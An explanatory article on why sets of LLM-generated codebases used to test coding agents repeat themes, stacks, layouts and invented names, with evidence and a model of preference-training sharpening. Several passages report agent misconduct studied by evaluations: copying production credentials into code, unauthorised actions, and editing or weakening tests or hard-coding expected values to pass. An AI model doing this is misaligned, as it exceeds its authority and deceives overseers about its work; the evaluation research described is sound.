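# Repetition across sets of generated codebases for testing coding agents

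## How generated codebases are used to test coding agents

A coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it act on a software project. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of the damage agents can do while they work, lists the usual actions: moving through a repository (the folder that holds a project's files), changing code, running shell commands and executing tests to reach a goal that the user states in ordinary language. The output of each tool goes into the model's context, the text from which it produces its next step. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) notes that this loop can lead to much more complex behaviour than a direct request for code. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are coding agents.

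Testing a coding agent requires a project for it to work in, and evaluators often have a language model write these projects. Each project may look plausible alone while the set as a whole repeats the same sort of application, built the same way, with the same invented people in it.

The tests discussed here are mostly behavioural evaluations, which measure how often an agent does something specific while working on a task, such as deleting files that nobody mentioned. Whether the agent can complete the task, such as fixing a bug, is measured by a capability test. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic that generates behavioural evaluations, reports an elicitation rate, which is the share of runs in which a judge model scores the presence of the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10.

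*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure that ordinary tests miss. A user asks an agent to migrate an old database to a new schema. The working directory holds two database files and a configuration file that contains production credentials. An agent that stays within its authority refers to the credentials through an environment variable, a named setting outside the code. All four agents in the example instead copied the credentials into the migration script. The migration worked, so they would have received full marks on a benchmark that scores only task completion.

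Qu and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5, and the software around the model accounted for more of this variation than the model did. The *target* of an evaluation, meaning the coding agent being tested, is therefore the model plus the software around it.

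Researchers test coding agents partly because of the harm these agents could do if something went wrong. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine routes to catastrophic harm in a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. They judged that six, including hidden backdoors in code, centrally involve the kind of access a coding agent has.

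### Why evaluators generate the projects

Some evaluators use real software instead of generated codebases. For part of the first 16 scenarios in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, a programmer picked an open-source project that matched a pattern of real use, generated a candidate scenario with the assistant, then revised it for realism, anonymity and verifiability. This works, but a programmer has to spend time on every such scenario.

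Real repositories also work less well for tests that involve secrets. A company's private repository may hold customer records and working passwords, which a careless agent could expose during the test. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents leak credentials, avoids this problem by using fictional brands, synthetic credentials with a prefix that identifies them as such, and a sandbox that never contacts a live service. A fixed program assembles its scenarios without a language model, but the same reason for inventing the contents applies when a model writes the files.

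Generated codebases also give the evaluator control over the situation. Real repositories seldom contain exactly the temptation that an evaluator wants to study, and almost never contain it in several versions. Qu and colleagues vary how the user's permission appears in a scenario. The user may say nothing about it, or may give or refuse it explicitly or implicitly, in the prompt, the README or a code comment. With an invented project, the evaluator can change the permission and keep everything else the same.

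The third consideration is the effort of building the tests, for which the evidence is less direct. The announcement of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool in which one model audits another, says that building an evaluation by hand takes substantial engineering effort to set up environments, write test cases and implement the scoring. Anthropic reports that it took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate four Bloom suites of 100 distinct runs each. That isn't a measure of the time needed to generate 400 codebases, though, because Bloom and Petri have a model simulate the replies of the target's tools. A "file" may exist only as text that the simulating model produces when the target tries to open it.

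Generated codebases come in two forms. Some are real files in a sandbox, where commands run. Others exist only in a simulated conversation, where a model (called the auditor in Petri) writes the user's messages and the project's contents as it goes. In both cases, the *generator* is the language model that writes the codebase. Generating the simulated form is harder in one way, because the generator must keep an imaginary repository consistent over dozens of requests.

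### One project, from prompt to test run

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a target will tamper with tests the user told it to leave alone. This example uses an invented project but follows steps from published pipelines.

The evaluator first prompts the generator to write a realistic back-end project that a company might maintain, with a test suite. Before writing any code, the generator produces a *specification*, a short description of the project's purpose, language, framework, layout and names. For example, it might propose ParcelHub, a parcel-tracking service for a regional courier, written in Python with the FastAPI web framework and a PostgreSQL database. The specification might also put the source code in a folder named `app` and name the lead engineer Maya. A project's *stack* is its language, framework, database and main libraries.

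The evaluator's prompt asked only for a back-end project, so the generator had to choose the industry, the stack and a person's name (Maya). A generator's *default* for a feature is the value it picks most often when the prompt leaves that feature open.

Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) describe the most complete version of this pipeline, SWE-Playground, in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*. They built it to train agents and did not use it to evaluate behaviour, but an evaluator needs the same steps. Their prompt for the project proposal is much stricter than the one above and would rule out ParcelHub. It requires several components, a minimum amount of core logic, a text-only interface that scripts can drive, and exact input and output formats. It excludes simple applications that only create, read, update and delete records, in favour of projects such as custom parsers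 and compilers.

A model then splits the project into at most five phases, each phase into modules, and each module into tasks about the size of one pull request (a single proposed change to the code). Every task gets a checklist of the tests it will need. Next, an agent lays out the repository: the folders, named but empty functions, the list of dependencies, and the files for Docker, a program that builds an isolated environment for running the project. One agent then writes the tests for a task, another fills in the functions until those tests pass, and the pipeline moves to the next task. Before the final check, the pipeline restores the original tests in case the agent has edited them to get a pass.

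At this point ParcelHub works, but the evaluator needs it to have a fault. In SWE-Playground, a model can propose a bug and an agent can insert it, with a newly failing test to confirm that the insertion succeeded. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses scenarios that combine a real bug with a test that also contains an impossible assertion, a requirement that no change to the code can satisfy. In ParcelHub, the bug might shift delivery dates by a day, and the impossible assertion might require one parcel to have two different delivery dates.

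The next step is the build check. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common form of it for training environments made from real repositories: the Docker environment must build, and the test script must fail before the known fix and pass after it. An impossible test can never pass, so the evaluator has to adapt this rule. A sensible version would require the known fix to repair everything except the planted assertion. Otherwise, a target might fail for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

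A project can also build successfully and still be a poor test. Qu and colleagues assemble scenarios from libraries of fragments instead of having a model write whole codebases. They require that a cautious agent can complete the task and that reference runs of increasing recklessness set off increasingly many traps. Of 3,914 distinct candidates, 1,000 passed all their checks. In the ParcelHub case, a cautious agent would fix the dates, leave the test alone and tell the user that one assertion cannot hold.

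The target receives the project and a user message asking it to fix the failing test and change only the code. It reads files, runs the tests, makes edits, and runs the tests again, and eventually reaches an assertion that will not pass. A judge model then reads the transcript. In Kissane and colleagues' study, the judge looks for altered or deleted tests, weakened assertions, and code that just returns the value the test expects. It does not count a run against the target if the user gave permission or said something like "do whatever it takes".

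ParcelHub and this task together make one scenario. The *scenario set* is all the scenarios in one evaluation, each with its own codebase and task. An evaluation can have many more runs than projects. Zhu and colleagues, for example, collected 704 recorded runs from 28 generated projects. An obvious way to get a hundred codebases is to send the same prompt a hundred times.

### Projects that look alike only side by side

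Here are three projects that might come back from the ParcelHub prompt. All three are invented for illustration.

- ParcelHub tracks deliveries for a regional courier. It runs on FastAPI and PostgreSQL, with code in `app/routers`, `app/models` and `app/services`. Maya, the lead engineer, has left a note about late scans.
- ClinicFlow books appointments for a group of dental practices. FastAPI handles the requests and PostgreSQL stores them. The booking rules are in `app/services`, under a comment in which Maya asks for a fix to double bookings.
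- StockPilot counts inventory for a chain of garden centres. Its FastAPI endpoints are in `app/routers`, its PostgreSQL tables in `app/models`. The README sends questions about reorder levels to Maya.

Any one of these seems plausible on its own. Couriers do track parcels, FastAPI is a reasonable choice, and many engineers are named Maya. Read together, they are plainly the same project with the details changed. In each one, staff use a web service to update the status of records. Every product name joins two short words, and the stack, folders and engineer are always the same.

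This is *cross-sample homogeneity*, meaning similarity among the separately generated members of a set beyond what the shared prompt requires. If the prompt had required FastAPI and PostgreSQL, the common stack would not count, but the recurrence of Maya still would. Exact duplication is much narrower, and a program that looks for identical files could find none across the three projects.

Three similar examples could be a coincidence, since three real companies might also share a stack. Measuring repetition requires a larger set and something to compare it with. Nobody can hold several hundred codebases in mind at once, so one common aid is an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text or program so that similar items lie close together. A computer can then compare every project with every other. Deciding how close is too close is harder, and the vectors alone don't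 provide a threshold.

A related term, *mode collapse*, refers to a model's tendency, under a given prompt, to concentrate its outputs on a few likely answers when many would be valid. For example, a collapsed generator might nearly always write a small record-keeping service, even though there are thousands of reasonable back-end projects. The causes lie partly in the model's training and partly in how people sample from it. Cross-sample homogeneity, by contrast, is a property of the finished set, so an evaluator who dictates a different specification for every project may get a fairly varied set from a badly collapsed generator. Zhu and colleagues ask for several proposals in one request expressly to prevent mode collapse.

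Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones, until the rarer kinds of material drop out. It differs from mode collapse in that it requires successive rounds of training, whereas one unchanged model could generate ParcelHub, ClinicFlow and StockPilot in an afternoon.

Repetition can also occur inside a single program. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 code models released in 2023 and 2024, counting characters, statements and whole blocks that recur within one output. These measures apply to one program at a time, so ParcelHub could score as well on them as hand-written code and still match its two sibling codebases in every respect that matters to an evaluator.

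In practice, repetition across a set of generated codebases is most easily confused with flaws visible in a single project. Kissane and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. One reason it gave for correct picks was that the audit looked "too clean". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes similar faults in simulated environments, such as suspiciously convenient tools and tool replies that seem obviously fake. Such flaws can give a capable target model reason to suspect a test. But the judge model compared one generated project with one real transcript at a time, so its comparisons don't show what generated projects have in common. An evaluator could add clutter to ParcelHub, ClinicFlow and StockPilot until each passes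 for a real project, and still have three FastAPI services, each with an engineer named Maya.

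## Which features repeat from project to project

ParcelHub, ClinicFlow and StockPilot show what repetition could look like, but they are not evidence about real generators. One way to check would be to count the themes, stacks, folder layouts and names across a few hundred codebases that a model wrote for an evaluation, but none of the studies discussed here did that. In those studies, models wrote the opening code of a project, one addition to an existing project, or short stories. Each of these tasks resembles only part of what a generator does.

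The evidence that models repeat themselves when they choose a stack is firm. The evidence that they repeat personal names is also firm, but it comes from fiction. There are only hints that they repeat themes, layouts and project names.

Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. Armature, a company that sells growth services to makers of developer tools, had coding agents write 75 repositories in ten languages, with fake company names, API keys and git histories (records of past changes). These repositories closely resemble the codebases of a scenario set, but Armature built them to see which tools agents would add. Its agreement figures cover those tools, not how similar the repositories are.

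Armature also specified the main features. It took statistics on languages, frameworks, outside services, team sizes and codebase age from thousands of public GitHub repositories, adjusted them because startups publish more of their code than large enterprises do, and told the agents to build repositories that matched. The mix of languages in the 75 repositories therefore reflects Armature's instructions and is little evidence of the agents' defaults.

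### Application theme

The software studies below don't show how often a generator asked for "any realistic application" returns another booking or inventory system, because the researchers supplied the theme in each study. For example, to learn which web framework a model picks, researchers have to ask for a web server. The SWE-Playground prompt bans simple record-keeping applications, which suggests that its designers expected a generator to propose many of them, but this is only indirect evidence of how often a generator would do so by default.

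The nearest figures come from stories, not codebases. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) gave models five pictograms that every story had to include in a fixed order. It cites a companion study in which removing the pictograms raised the rate of near-duplicate stories from 38% to 71%, while the average embedding similarity between stories rose only from 0.271 to 0.312.

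A prompt for "a realistic back-end project" is closer to the condition without pictograms, so it seems reasonable to expect many repeated themes. Because this extrapolates from stories to code, it could overestimate or underestimate the repetition. A codebase has to run, which may push a generator towards familiar applications, but it is also much longer than a short story, which leaves more room for two projects with the same theme to differ. The 38% figure means that many stories were near-duplicates even with five required elements each.

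The blog Substratia has a similar anecdote. Its author gave Claude Sonnet the same prompt about metafiction, AI and grief in fresh sessions, and eight of the ten stories featured a researcher or scientist. Ten stories is a tiny sample, and a prompt about AI makes scientist characters more likely.

### Language and stack

The best-controlled measurement of stacks is now dated, because its models are from 2023 and 2024. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and four open models. They wrote five short briefs for kinds of Python project that several good libraries could support, and asked each model 100 times per brief to "write the initial code". Every request started a fresh session with default settings. This is close to an evaluator sending the same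 prompt a hundred times, except that the models wrote opening code and not a finished repository.

For the database project, seven models imported SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, in every response, and the eighth did so in 99%. For the web scraper, all eight models used Beautiful Soup and Requests in every response. The models differed on the other three briefs. The table shows the core library that each of three models used most often, with the share of responses that used it.

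| Brief | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2.5-Coder | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | PyTorch, 100% | TensorFlow, 100% | Keras, 100% |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 24% | Ray, 100% | Dask, 100% |
| Web server | FastAPI, 48% | Flask, 100% | Flask, 100% |

The *top share* is the fraction of a set that has the most common value of a feature. In the deep-learning row, all three models have a top share of 100%, each with a different library. Averaging over models obscures this repetition. Dask's share of the distributed-computing responses was 52% over all eight models, but an evaluator who used Mistral-7B as the generator would have found Dask in every project. Most scenario sets presumably come from one generator, so the single-model figure is the relevant one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a real mixture for two of the three briefs, so a strong default isn't inevitable.

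To test the choice of programming language, Twist and colleagues wrote five more briefs for which Python is a poor fit, including a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application. Across the 40 pairings of these briefs with eight models, Python was the most used language in 23 and JavaScript in 8. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. Five of the models wrote the trading platform in Python in all 100 responses.

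They also asked the models to list the best languages for the same projects. In just 7 of the 40 cases, the language at the top of a model's list was also the one it used most often. An evaluator therefore can't learn a generator's defaults by asking about them, and has to generate projects and count the choices they contain.

On 525 small Python tasks, each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions. The count is therefore weak evidence for the lack of diversity that Twist and colleagues infer from it. Better evidence of a default is that models often used NumPy, a library for numerical work, where it wasn't needed. It appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

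#### What newer models add to a project

Much more recent figures come from *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026 by Amplifying, a research firm that sells private benchmarks to the makers of developer tools. Amplifying tested Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 in four small starter repositories: a Next.js web application, a Python API, a single-page React application and a command-line tool. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool with requests such as "add caching", without naming a product. Amplifying reset the repository after every prompt and repeated the procedure three times, which gave 810 responses, 761 of them with an identifiable choice.

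In some categories, Fable 5 made the same choice every time. It chose GitHub Actions, a service that runs builds and tests automatically, in 55 of 55 cases, and the payment processor Stripe in 21 of 21. Its choices varied much more in other categories. It chose PostgreSQL as the database in 24 of 45 cases, and its most common file-storage service in 13 of 43. The cases aren't independent samples, since all 21 Stripe choices came from repeated questions about the same two repositories.

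The most common choice changed with the stack in 13 of the 20 categories. For sending email, Fable 5 used Resend in 86% of the Next.js cases, but in the Python API it wrote its own mail code 60% of the time. Tests used Vitest in 80% of cases in both web front ends and pytest in 100% of cases in Python. A large part of the stack seems to follow from the language and framework, so a generator that always starts with FastAPI will probably repeat many smaller choices as well. An evaluator who changes only the framework may also change some of the others.

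These runs don't measure whole-project generation, because the starter repository had already fixed the theme, language and framework, the choices that most shape a generated codebase. In the firm's February edition, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) admit that this makes some results circular, such as FastAPI winning in a FastAPI project. They also had Claude Code extract the choices from its own responses, which could introduce a bias.

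In the February edition, the wording of a request made little difference. Ong and Vikati phrased each question five ways, and the answer stayed the same 76% of the time on average. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories when JavaScript and Python projects were compared separately. However, all three are Anthropic models with similar training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about other generators.

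A tool chosen 100% of the time can also be a realistic choice, since many real companies use GitHub Actions and Stripe. To judge whether a set overuses them, an evaluator needs a *reference distribution*, which is how often each value occurs in the real codebases that the set is meant to represent. Amplifying reports its shares without one, so they show that Fable 5 repeats itself but not how far its choices differ from those of developers.

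#### Differences between agents

Armature's comparison of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor has the widest coverage. Armature ran 16,893 sessions and published the 5,292 it considered valid and ready. All three agents chose the same tool in only 42% of the comparisons. For voice features, for example, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi.

Low agreement between agents can coexist with heavy repetition within a category. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), which summarises Armature's data, reports that agents chose Stripe in nine of ten payment decisions, the database host Neon in 66% of database decisions, and Amazon S3 in 45% of file storage decisions. Amplifying found that Fable 5 never picked Neon as a database. Because Neon hosts PostgreSQL, the two datasets may reflect much the same behaviour, with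 Armature counting the host and Amplifying the technology.

Armature also noticed that agents tended to write their own solutions when they had to implement a feature without asking questions. It therefore added a simulated user, played by a second model, who approved the agent's recommendation or told it to choose. With this user present, agents built less themselves, and they began to choose Cloudflare's storage service in sessions where they had always chosen Amazon's before. A generator in an automated pipeline usually has nobody to ask, so if Armature's observation holds there too, generated codebases should contain more home-made components than the published tool shares suggest.

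Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, compared Codex with GPT-5.3 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 1,470 responses. The two agents agreed on the top choice in 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those seven the choice was custom code. They disagreed sharply over Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which in its category accounted for 63% of Claude Code's choices and 13% of Codex's. Amplifying (2026) also reports that asking the same questions in English and in Chinese led to different choices. Mixing generators would therefore probably make the third-party tools in a set more varied, but it might do much less to reduce how often agents write small components by hand.

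### Directory layout

There are no measurements of how often layouts repeat, only indirect evidence. Twist and colleagues recorded every module that the generated code imported. For the database project, 96% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses imported `models`, as did 11% of GPT-4o-mini's, and a few others imported `database` or `db`. These look like other files in the same project rather than published libraries. If so, Llama-3.2-3B's code nearly always relied on a file or folder named `models`. The other six models' code had no such imports, possibly because it was all in one file, in which case there was no layout to repeat.

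In a second case from Amplifying's report, two models asked to add caching to the Python API chose the same path for a new file. Sonnet 4.5 proposed `src/cache.py` and Fable 5 created it, although Sonnet 4.5 planned to use the Redis database and Fable 5 wrote its own cache. This is only one example from each model, and the project already kept its main file in `src`, so any programmer joining it would probably have chosen the same path.

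The framework also determines part of a project's layout. Next.js turns the folders under `app` into a website's addresses, so two Next.js projects that use this feature must look partly alike. FastAPI doesn't require folders named `routers` or `services`, so if those recurred in a hundred generated projects, the repetition would come from the generator. A count of layouts that ignored this difference would mostly measure the repeated stack a second time.

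Layouts plausibly repeat strongly, since the stack does, but nothing here establishes it. Twist and colleagues list architecture and data structures among the coding preferences that researchers have yet to study.

### Names of projects and identifiers

There is little evidence that generators favour names like ParcelHub, though anyone who has asked a model for a product name will probably recognise the style. Three of the four starter repositories in Ong and Vikati's February study have names of this type: TaskFlow, DataPipeline and InvoiceTracker. The fourth, `deployctl`, follows the convention for command-line tools. These are four names in one study's test materials, so they can't show what any generator does by default.

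Substratia's ten stories included fictional AI systems named ARIA, ECHO and GriefCompanion. The post reports as a pattern that 100% of the AI names contained vowels, but this would be true of almost any set of pronounceable names, so it doesn't show repetition.

Repeated identifiers, meaning the names of functions, classes and variables, are also hard to interpret because human programmers repeat them too. Fable 5 named the cache it wrote itself `TTLCache`, from "time to live", the standard term for how long an entry stays valid, and a human could easily have picked the same name. Likewise, several delivery services may each have a class named `Shipment` because they all deal in shipments. A repeated identifier counts as a generator's habit only if it occurs more often than in real projects with the same theme and stack, and none of the studies here makes that comparison.

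### Invented people and companies

Personal names are the most thoroughly measured feature apart from the stack, although the data comes entirely from fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German, and extracted 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names. When given no instructions about naming, a model gave its most common name to a little over a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most frequent names in all four languages.

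Mozo Quesada and colleagues also calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories have the same name. It averaged 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would give. The chance was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Llama 3.3 70B used a proper name in 12% of its stories, so it had little opportunity to repeat one. Reasoning didn't reduce the repetition in the four model families where the researchers could compare versions with and without a reasoning mode.

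Unlike the tool studies, this one can compare the models' choices with a reference distribution, the names parents registered. The models used their most common names far more often than parents used theirs. Leo was the most common name in both the generated French stories and the French civil register, but it was given to 16.6% of the generated characters and only 0.7% of recorded births. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common registered names.

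Changing the language of the prompt changed which names appeared more than it reduced repetition. On average, two languages shared only about nine of their fifty most frequent names, and each language had its own frequently repeated names. An evaluator who uses some scenarios in Spanish and some in English might see fewer repeated names across the whole set while each half still drew on a narrow range of names.

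Codebases also contain names, for instance in commit histories, README files and sample customer records. The tendency to concentrate on a few names seems likely to carry over from fiction, but the particular names may well differ. The models in the fiction study were mostly small or inexpensive versions, none of them Claude models, and a story prompt encourages names like Elara that would look strange in a courier company's commit log.

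The remaining evidence on people is informal. In *AI Names*, Voss, surprised at how often Claude produced his own surname, asked it 100 times to name a spaceship pilot in a novel. It answered Kira Voss 31 times and Kira Vance 19 times. He had earlier seen Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen repeatedly for other characters, so the role in the prompt evidently affects which name is most common.

The news article *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* contains the anecdote closest to a codebase. Users noticed that when they ask ChatGPT to invent a software developer, it often chooses the name Marcus Chen. The article also describes research in which certain invented names tended to appear together. If that happens in code, the same lead engineer, reviewer and product manager could appear in project after project. Replacing one repeated name, such as Maya, would then leave the others unchanged.

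There is even less evidence on invented companies. Substratia lists NeuraTech as an employer in its Claude stories but doesn't report how many of the ten used it. Armature's 75 repositories all have fake company names, and counting how often those names repeat would be a useful start.

### Defaults change with the model version

The Amplifying studies gave successive Claude models the same prompts and starter repositories, so they show how quickly default choices can change. Custom code made up 11% of Sonnet 4.5's choices and 21.4% of Fable 5's. The three models with training data up to August 2025 ranged from 11% to 13.7%, while the two with data up to January 2026 were at 20.5% and 21.4%. The largest change was in caching, where Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases.

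The leading products also changed. In the Python API, the top library for database access was SQLModel in the February edition, with 72%, and SQLAlchemy in July, with 73%. Amplifying lists earlier replacements too, including Jest by Vitest for tests. GitHub Actions and Stripe kept their lead throughout, so some defaults last much longer than others. Version changes also don't reliably make a model's choices more varied, since the Python project had a single dominant library in each edition.

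Even models of the same generation can choose different tools. On 248 prompts that both answered, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to use an existing product or write custom code, but only 80% on the exact tool. For feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, Fable 5 picked PostHog in all nine of its answers, while Opus 4.8 split its nine among three services.

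The names that models repeat have probably changed too, though the comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), a study of bias in generated stories, counted Sarah 9,541 times in one group of ChatGPT 3.5 stories. Two years later, the names that stood out were Elara and Elias.

A list of known defaults therefore goes out of date quickly. If an evaluator bans FastAPI and the name Maya because they kept appearing in last year's scenario set, the new generator may seldom produce either one, while repeating other values that nobody has counted.

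## Why separate generations converge

When an evaluator sends the ParcelHub prompt a hundred times, each request starts a new session with no record of the other projects. Having already written four booking systems therefore doesn't make the generator less likely to write a fifth. A human team writing the same set would probably notice the repetition by the second booking system and choose something else.

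Each project is therefore a separate draw from the generator's probability distribution for that prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) describes direct prompting as a process in which each response depends only on the prompt. If a single request asks for five items, each item also depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repeating them.

Separate calls produce heavy repetition only when the generator's choices are concentrated on a few themes, and making the calls separately does nothing to reduce that concentration. A hundred projects form 4,950 pairs. If a generator chose evenly among 1,000 themes, only about five of those pairs would share a theme. If it instead chose among four themes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance that two projects match would be the sum of the squared probabilities, or 30%, and almost 1,500 pairs would share a theme.

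Sending the same prompt more times may add little variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used small problems with many correct answers, which a program can check and tell apart. Their Python problems accept several hundred different results on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced only one to four of them in about 500 requests per problem. Across seven leading models and all the kinds of problem they tried, two correct answers to the same problem differed just 23% of the time. Choosing an answer to a puzzle has little in common with choosing a theme for a codebase, but the result shows that hundreds of calls to a recent model can yield hardly more variety than a handful.

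### How preference training sharpens the distribution

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. They then train it to respond to requests using example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, people rate or compare responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind of response people prefer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters reward typical text even when it is no better than the alternatives. They cite psychological findings that people like what is familiar and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a measure of typicality, they use the probability that a base model gives to a response. For a fixed prompt, the reward for a response y is then:

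`reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log base(y)`

Here base(y) is the base model's probability for the response, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The full version has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and later cancels out.

Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A known result gives the best distribution for this objective, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

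`trained(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)`

Substituting the reward brings in the factor exp(α × log base(y) / β), which equals base(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of base(y) gives:

`trained(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)`

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, which makes common responses more likely and rare ones less likely. A smaller β weakens the penalty and makes this effect stronger.

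If the four themes are equally good, the quality term drops out. The exponent is then 2 when α = β and 4 when α = 3β. With an exponent of 2, squaring the shares gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing each by their total of 0.30 turns them back into shares.

| Theme | Base model | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| Inventory | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Delivery tracking | 20% | 13% | 5% |
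| Compiler | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Chance that two projects match | 30% | 39% | 58% |

At exponent 4, a set of 100 projects has about a 75% chance of containing no compilers, although compilers made up a tenth of the base model's projects.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that raters add typicality to quality, and the example assumes equal quality. The equal-quality assumption matters a lot because dividing quality by a small β magnifies small differences. If raters preferred inventory systems by an amount equal to β, the weight of those systems would grow by a factor of about 2.7, enough to overtake booking systems at exponent 2.

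The table also treats each theme as a single response. The formula applies to whole texts, and a theme's share is the sum over all the texts with that theme. Suppose a base model writes courier systems 60% of the time, spread evenly over 60 texts, and clinic systems 40% of the time, spread evenly over ten. Each clinic text is four times as likely as each courier text, so an exponent of 2 raises the clinic systems' share to 73%. Sharpening can therefore favour a theme that the model writes with less variation over one that it writes more often.

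#### What Zhang and colleagues measured

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

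Quality includes more than correctness, though. A typical response may also be clearer or better organised, which raters would have good reason to reward, so the estimate of α may partly reflect real quality.

In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more probable response about 54% to 62% of the time. The rater in one of these was GPT-4, so automated judges may share the bias. None of this involved people rating software projects.

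The measured α needs to be rescaled before it is used in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the difference over the whole response is 200 times the difference in averages, so an α of 0.57 shrinks to about 0.003. With β set to 0.1 for illustration, the exponent is 6.7 without this correction and 1.03 with it. A codebase of many thousands of tokens would widen the gap. The measurement supports the direction of the effect but provides almost no information about its size.

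### Fewer algorithms in generated solutions

The best-known evidence of narrowing in code comes from models released in 2024. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) took 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. For each problem, they sampled 20 correct Python solutions written by people, then sent the same prompt 100 times to GPT-4 and 200 times to Claude 3 Sonnet. They kept only the problems for which at least 20 of the generated solutions were correct.

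Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label the algorithms in each solution from a fixed list. They then compared solutions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two solutions share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If one solution uses sorting and a greedy search and another uses sorting and a binary search, they share one label out of three and score 0.33.

The generated solutions covered a narrower range of algorithms than the human ones, and for most problems the average overlap was high. A plagiarism detector gave the human solutions a score of zero on every problem, but gave the generated solutions very high scores.

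Some of this narrowing was useful. The models' solutions were more than twice as accurate as the average human submission and ran faster, so the models may have converged partly because they had found the better algorithm. Repeated themes in generated codebases don't help an evaluator in this way, because no theme, such as a booking system or a parser, is more correct than another.

The comparison is also between one model and many people. A single programmer who solved the same problem 20 times would repeat a lot of code too. This is still the relevant comparison for an evaluator, because the real codebases that a scenario set represents come from many teams.

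Wu and colleagues suspect that preference training is the main cause, but their evidence comes from book reviews. They averaged the positivity of each book's reviews and calculated the share of books in the most positive band. That share was 2.8% for human reviews, 5.9% for the base model Llama 2 13B, 44.7% for a version with supervised fine-tuning and 82.1% for a version with preference training. Even in these results, fine-tuning on example answers accounts for a large shift without any preference training.

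### Training on code that has to run

In another common stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than a human rater checks the model's attempt at a task, for example by running tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Every correct solution earns the same reward, even if the model has produced it many times before.

d'Aliberti and colleagues explain how this can narrow a model's output. A solution with a small early lead turns up more often among the attempts, so training reinforces it more often and the lead grows. A rare solution soon stops turning up at all, and training can't reinforce something that the model never tries. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, its correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training it solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. Afterwards,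 with one common training method, that number fell to as few as 22.

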